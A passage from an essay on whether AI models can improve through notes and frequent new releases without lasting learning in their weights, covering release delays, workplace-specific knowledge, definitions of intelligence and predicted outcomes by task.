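Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Patel's argument about on-the-job learning would lead us to expect the same. But we would also expect it if companies simply take years to reorganise around a new technology, so we can't use the lack of a large effect to decide between the two explanations.

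### When the maker learns

A model with fixed weights doesn't stay in use for long. Its maker sees where it fails, collects new data and releases a better one, so customers see a product that improves with experience.

The Fermat project may be an example of this. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run with a newer model, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens. The agents worked without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them, using only general tools such as a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes. The newer model seems to have been better at keeping a big project organized, but the comparison isn't fair because the second team had far more agents, each on its own virtual machine, and started with 47 lemmas from the first proof.

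Later models can also learn from users' work. OpenAI can't rule out that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. If the data did help, they taught the company's next model something without knowing it and had no control over what it learned.

Learning of this kind comes with a delay. If new knowledge turns up steadily between releases, then:

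average delay = (gap between releases ÷ 2) + time to train and test

Suppose a company releases a model every 60 days and needs 90 days to train and test each one. New knowledge then takes 120 days on average to reach users. Releasing a model every day would still leave a delay of about 90 days unless training and testing also became faster. A narrow update with automatic checks can avoid most of this delay, as Cursor's does.

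Releasing new models more often won't supply knowledge that belongs to one workplace. An employer may forbid the model's maker to train on its records. Even with permission, the maker could hardly put one firm's prices and plans into a model that the firm's competitors also use. Some local knowledge is also wrong elsewhere. One laboratory's rule for recognising a macrophage on its own slides may be misleading in another laboratory, and a shared model can't use both rules unless its input identifies the laboratory. The remaining options are to keep local knowledge in notes that the model reads or to train separate weights for each customer.

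### Words and facts

Some of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on every measurement. Hendrycks and colleagues count lasting memory as part of general intelligence, while OpenAI defines it in terms of economically valuable work and doesn't mention memory. No experiment can show which definition is correct, whether a model's notes are part of its mind, or whether an improvement made by its maker counts as the model's own learning.

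The factual dispute is about what a model can do with fixed weights, good notes and a new release every few months. On some work, both sides should now expect the same result:

| Work | If lasting learning in the weights is necessary | If notes and new releases are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem from published mathematics | The model does well | The model does well |
| Forecasting public events | The model does well | The model does well |
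| Editing one podcast for a year | It improves little between releases | It improves about as fast as a new editor |
| Judging one laboratory's slides | It stays at the level of a competent stranger | After enough corrections, it matches the staff |
| Playing a hundred games against one opponent | The opponent learns its habits and overtakes it | It records those habits and changes them |

Psychotherapy would be an especially hard case for a model with fixed weights. Privacy keeps almost all sessions out of the training data, so new releases may not help much, and what works with one client may fail with another. The model could use session notes, as human therapists do. But if it still treated a client as a stranger would after reading a year of notes, and a human therapist with the same notes did not, the therapist must have learned something that the notes left out.
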